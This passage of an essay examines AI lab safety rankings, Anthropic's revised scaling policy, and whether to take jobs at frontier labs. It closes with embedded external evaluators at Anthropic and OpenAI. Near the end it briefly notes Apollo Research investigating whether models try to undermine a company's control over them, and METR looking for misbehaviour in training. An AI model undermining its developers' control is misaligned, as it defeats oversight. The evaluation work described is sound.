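In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Williams and Freund (2026) examined the company's reasons for the change. Anthropic's main argument is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections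 or a pause.

Anthropic kept the protections it already had. But it had planned to reach level 4 on RAND's security scale as its models advanced, and it changed that plan into a recommendation for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promised a public Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports.

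Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred honesty about Anthropic's constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. They pointed out that the old promise had always been conditional, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They also thought that a company that blames competition for its retreat should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

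People had evidently trusted the promise more than the footnote justified. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter under his post said Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had acted on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made the commitments.

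This is the best evidence that misplaced trust led people to work at Anthropic, though it is mostly second-hand. The trust came from the company's own policy and from employees who explained it to their friends. Outsiders' praise, the source of trust in the laundering argument, may have helped, but none of these accounts mentions a scorecard.

The idea that a good reputation makes politicians lenient has even less support. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in early 2026 because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release. But the critics mostly have in mind laws that never pass, and it is hard to know why a law didn't pass. Samin's complaint about lobbying concerns what Anthropic asked legislators to do, and doesn't show that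 they listened because they thought the company was safe.

### Companies that judge themselves by their rivals

Labs, like the outsiders who rank them, sometimes grade on a curve. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered risk relative to competitors' models. If a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker protections, a company may weaken its own. The reasoning is that the dangerous capability is already available, so one company's strictness would hardly make the world safer.

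Williams and colleagues doubted that companies could apply this reasoning reliably. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, and companies keep much of this secret. It would also have to be sure that relaxing its own protections wouldn't add to the total risk. It probably would for harms such as bad health advice, which grow with the number of users. People might also combine two models to do something that neither could do alone.

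Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten decisions in a row each raise the total risk by 5%, it ends up 63% higher. According to the brief, an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

In its framework, OpenAI says that in such a case it would keep its protections "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". It could keep that promise while becoming less safe, as long as the other developer was worse. Similarly, the leader in a ranking can get worse and stay first. In the Summer 2026 index, Anthropic could have lost 0.37 points and still led.

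Williams and colleagues also suggest that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium", making it easier to attract customers, partners and talented staff. They don't try to measure it. Critics fear this same effect, but here it gives companies a reason to behave well. It can do so only if customers and recruits pay attention to how safe a company is, not just whether it is ahead.

Anthropic's new policy contains one promise that could help competition improve safety. If a competitor has more effective protections, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. The promise doesn't require Anthropic to do more in areas where it is already ahead.

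## What the ranking can tell someone choosing where to work

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers that do good, recommends AI Lab Watch for comparing companies' public behaviour on safety. The guide reports that Anthropic has the highest overall score, followed by OpenAI and then DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. It doesn't give the scores, so readers can't tell from it how far even Anthropic falls short.

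Critics of rankings worry about this omission. But elsewhere the guide warns that one of the labs could cause an existential catastrophe, and that anyone who works there might contribute to it.

The order is also out of date, because DeepMind had overtaken OpenAI by July 2025 and 80,000 Hours last revised the guide substantially in August 2024. In March 2026, six months after Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the scorecard, the guide still said that AI Lab Watch "continually assesses" the companies on criteria that include internal governance, though the 2025 scorecard had no governance category. 80,000 Hours hadn't corrected any of this by 2 September 2026.

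A footnote in the guide discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that she owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The footnote doesn't mention that Karnofsky also works at Anthropic, where he led the rewrite of the RSP. The guide also thanks Stein-Perlman for his feedback. The adviser, the scorer and the top-ranked company belong to a fairly small circle, so a job seeker who hears good things about Anthropic from several people in it shouldn't treat their opinions as independent. These ties don't show that anyone slanted the advice.

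### The job and the lab

A few sentences of the guide cover the ranking, but far more of the guide is about what kind of job to take. 80,000 Hours thinks some of the best jobs for reducing catastrophic risk are targeted safety roles at frontier labs, including writing a company's safety policies. These jobs address particular dangers, so they can reduce the risk even if the company as a whole adds to it.

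Someone in sales, communications, HR or capability research mainly helps the company succeed, which brings very powerful AI closer and leaves less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours advises against these jobs unless the applicant trusts the company enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". A lab's overall conduct therefore matters much more to someone who would sell its products than to someone who would protect its model weights.

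A simple formula makes the difference easier to see:

total effect = the role's own effect + (boost to the lab × value of the lab's success)

The role's own effect is the good it does directly, for example by making a theft less likely. The boost is how much more the lab succeeds because it hired this person instead of the next-best candidate. The value of the lab's success is negative if the world is worse off when that lab gets ahead.

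All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose Lab A ranks above Lab B on safety, but each unit of success is worth −3 at Lab A and −4 at Lab B. (The ratio is the same as in the forum commenter's guess of −75 for Anthropic and −100 for an average AI company.)

| Job | Own effect | Boost to the lab | Total at Lab A | Total at Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 10 | −30 | −40 |
| Protecting model weights | 20 | 2 | +14 | +12 |

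A salesperson who follows the ranking would correctly choose Lab A over Lab B, but both jobs do harm, and turning both down would be better. The security engineer does good at either lab, and the choice of lab changes the total by only 2 points. If Lab B's security team were better run, so that the role's own effect there was 25, the engineer would do more good at Lab B (+17), despite its lower rank.

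A positive total isn't enough to justify taking a job, because the engineer may have a better option elsewhere. A job worth +16 at a nonprofit that tests AI models would beat both offers in the table.

The ranking also can't show whether a lab's success is good or bad. If Lab A's success were worth +1 per unit, the sales job there would come to +10, and an idealistic salesperson should consider it. 80,000 Hours argues that a responsible lab at the frontier could do good by setting an example, publishing valuable safety research and warning others of danger. Anthropic's RSP, for instance, seems to have influenced OpenAI and DeepMind to write similar policies, though that example looks less encouraging now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. 80,000 Hours also says that all these companies face the same huge commercial pressure, which makes them behave more alike.

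80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the argument that the boost is close to zero because somebody else will do a harmful job if one applicant turns it down. A company that makes an offer probably expects that person to do the job better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent.

It can be hard to tell whether a job is a targeted safety role, even when it appears on a list of recommended jobs. A critic complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board described openings at labs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, although they included IT support at OpenAI and a prompt engineer at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job, but according to the critic little else changed. Some support jobs may well be useful, and the guide gives the example of an operations role that helps a safety team work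 with the rest of the company.

### The case for always saying no

Several promising software engineers have asked Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier lab, and he always says no. Rogero, who favours a global halt to developing superhuman AI, argues that the labs' main product is research that makes AI more capable, that none of them is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment, and that anyone who helps them is therefore hastening human extinction.

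People have also asked him whose safety plan is the most promising. He thinks they should instead ask which lab could notice that its efforts were failing and would then stop building bigger models until it understood them better. He thinks every major lab fails this test. The standard is absolute, so Anthropic's place above its rivals makes no difference to him.

Rogero gives safety researchers the same answer. He thinks most safety work at the labs either helps them sell better products or gives them an excuse to keep going. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as a way to control models. It also made chatbots marketable. In terms of the formula, he thinks a safety job's own effect is smaller than applicants expect and its boost to the lab is larger. If the own effect were 4 and the boost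 5, a safety research job would come to −11 at Lab A and −16 at Lab B.

80,000 Hours agrees that alignment research can speed up AI, and uses the same example, but guesses that a lot of this research still reduces risk on balance. Nobody has measured whether Rogero or 80,000 Hours is right. Rogero's examples all come from research, and his argument is less persuasive for a job like protecting model weights, which does little to make a model more capable.

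He also rejects the idea that a lab needs good people inside to raise the alarm. Junior staff probably won't see the most important information, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may never be one piece of evidence that convinces everyone. He notes that many of OpenAI's safety-focused employees tried to steer the company from within and left. He suggests working on policy or at independent research groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which 80,000 Hours also suggests as alternatives.

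Rogero advises people who already work at a lab to leave, and recommends AI Lab Watch as a resource for that decision. An employee can use the scorecard to look up what their own company has failed to do, regardless of which company came first.

### Why Carlsmith went anyway

Joe Carlsmith shares much of this pessimism but took a job at Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky cofounded, which has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. In November 2025 he left to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He gave at least a 10% chance that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future, and he thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any of these companies, including Anthropic, to try to build it.

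Carlsmith joined mainly because of the particular job. He thought that the document could matter a great deal as AIs gained influence, that his background suited the work, and that, after years of writing about frontier labs from a distance, he would learn how one really operates. One objection to the role is that most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey such a document, so improving the text won't help much. Carlsmith gave this some weight, but he thought that an AI could also cause a catastrophe by following badly written instructions, and that many cases would fall somewhere between obedience and disobedience.

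His opinion of the company mattered less. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He didn't consider this decisive, because he knew people doing valuable safety work at institutions he thought much more likely to be harmful. But he said he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because of its attitude to safety, so a comparison between labs played some part.

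Carlsmith acknowledged that Anthropic may already employ too much of the AI safety community's talent. This could lead to groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He joined anyway, and described this as biting the bullet. A ranking could make the problem worse, because it points every reader to the same lab. If Anthropic has plenty of alignment researchers and another lab has few, the next researcher might do more good at the other lab, even if Anthropic deserves first place.

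He also worried that his move would lead people to trust Anthropic too much, and published his disagreements with the company partly to prevent this. Most new employees don't write thousands of words about what their employer gets wrong, so their friends may see only that a thoughtful person chose to work there.

A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's post, asked why he was comfortable accepting equity in Anthropic when his work might show that a model was unsafe to train or release, and he could lose a lot of money by saying so. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see the shares fall, but admitted that some risk of bias remained.

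Rogero and Carlsmith disagree most about whether people inside a lab can change anything, and the evidence is mixed. One participant in the job board argument said that insiders can at least keep a record of their concerns, and that capability researchers may take the risks more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says that OpenAI employees' concerns about the company's political activities led to "meaningful clarifications and commitments".

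In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported their claim that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. An applicant can't settle that dispute from outside, but has a good reason to ask what happened to the last person on the team who objected to something.

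### Evidence from inside the labs

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model, and that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier. In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies, so job candidates now have evidence that was unavailable to AI Lab Watch, which relied on public information.

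In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Under the previous terms, Anthropic could have blocked a METR review entirely, but it didn't block the one METR published that month.

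In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version Anthropic said a factor above 2 was plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative public description. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

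METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

For a job seeker, this counts both for and against Anthropic. The company let outsiders in and let them publish an unflattering conclusion, which few companies do. But it had sounded more certain in public than in its private report, so an applicant shouldn't rely on its published reports alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so an applicant can't fully check METR's reasoning either. Someone in a capability role would also be speeding up AI research that is already accelerating,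 and a safety researcher may have less time than expected before their work has to be ready.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, which it calls embedded assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

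The assessors at OpenAI have narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

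Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but said it didn't meet Altman's promise.

These assessments don't amount to a new ranking, because METR's main report on Anthropic is about the speed of research, its work at OpenAI is about misbehaviour in training, and neither programme covers DeepMind. The assessments are more useful to someone with a particular job in mind. For example, an applicant to OpenAI's alignment team could read Transluce's review when it comes out and ask the team what it plans to change.

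### Questions for the team

A table that rates whole companies doesn't rate individual managers or teams, who can determine whether a safety job has any effect. OpenAI's superalignment team is the best-known example. Several senior members left in 2024, citing a lack of support, and the team reportedly never got the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised. Someone who joined the team a year earlier would have had a poor chance of doing the work they were hired to do.

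The job can change too. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for other roles instead. It advises people to notice if a company steers them towards work they didn't come to do, and to be ready to quit.

Quitting is hard partly because pay is high and often rewards staying, and some employees remain longer than they think they should. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and Carlsmith lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies about Anthropic. A financial stake in a lab can also worry later employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators.

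Applicants can negotiate some of this before they sign. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he needs its approval only for writing about his work there, and can otherwise publish what he likes if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. He said he would see being unable to do the public writing he wanted as a strong reason to leave. Other applicants may not get the same terms.

Someone choosing where to work should also talk to people who have left. 80,000 Hours says that current employees are mostly honest about the good they think their company does, but that they work there partly because they believe in it.

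A job seeker can at least use the scorecard's category scores to decide what to ask. Anthropic's 3% for extreme security might attract a security engineer because so much remains to be done, but it might also mean that the company won't pay for the work. The engineer would have to find out from the security team whether it will.
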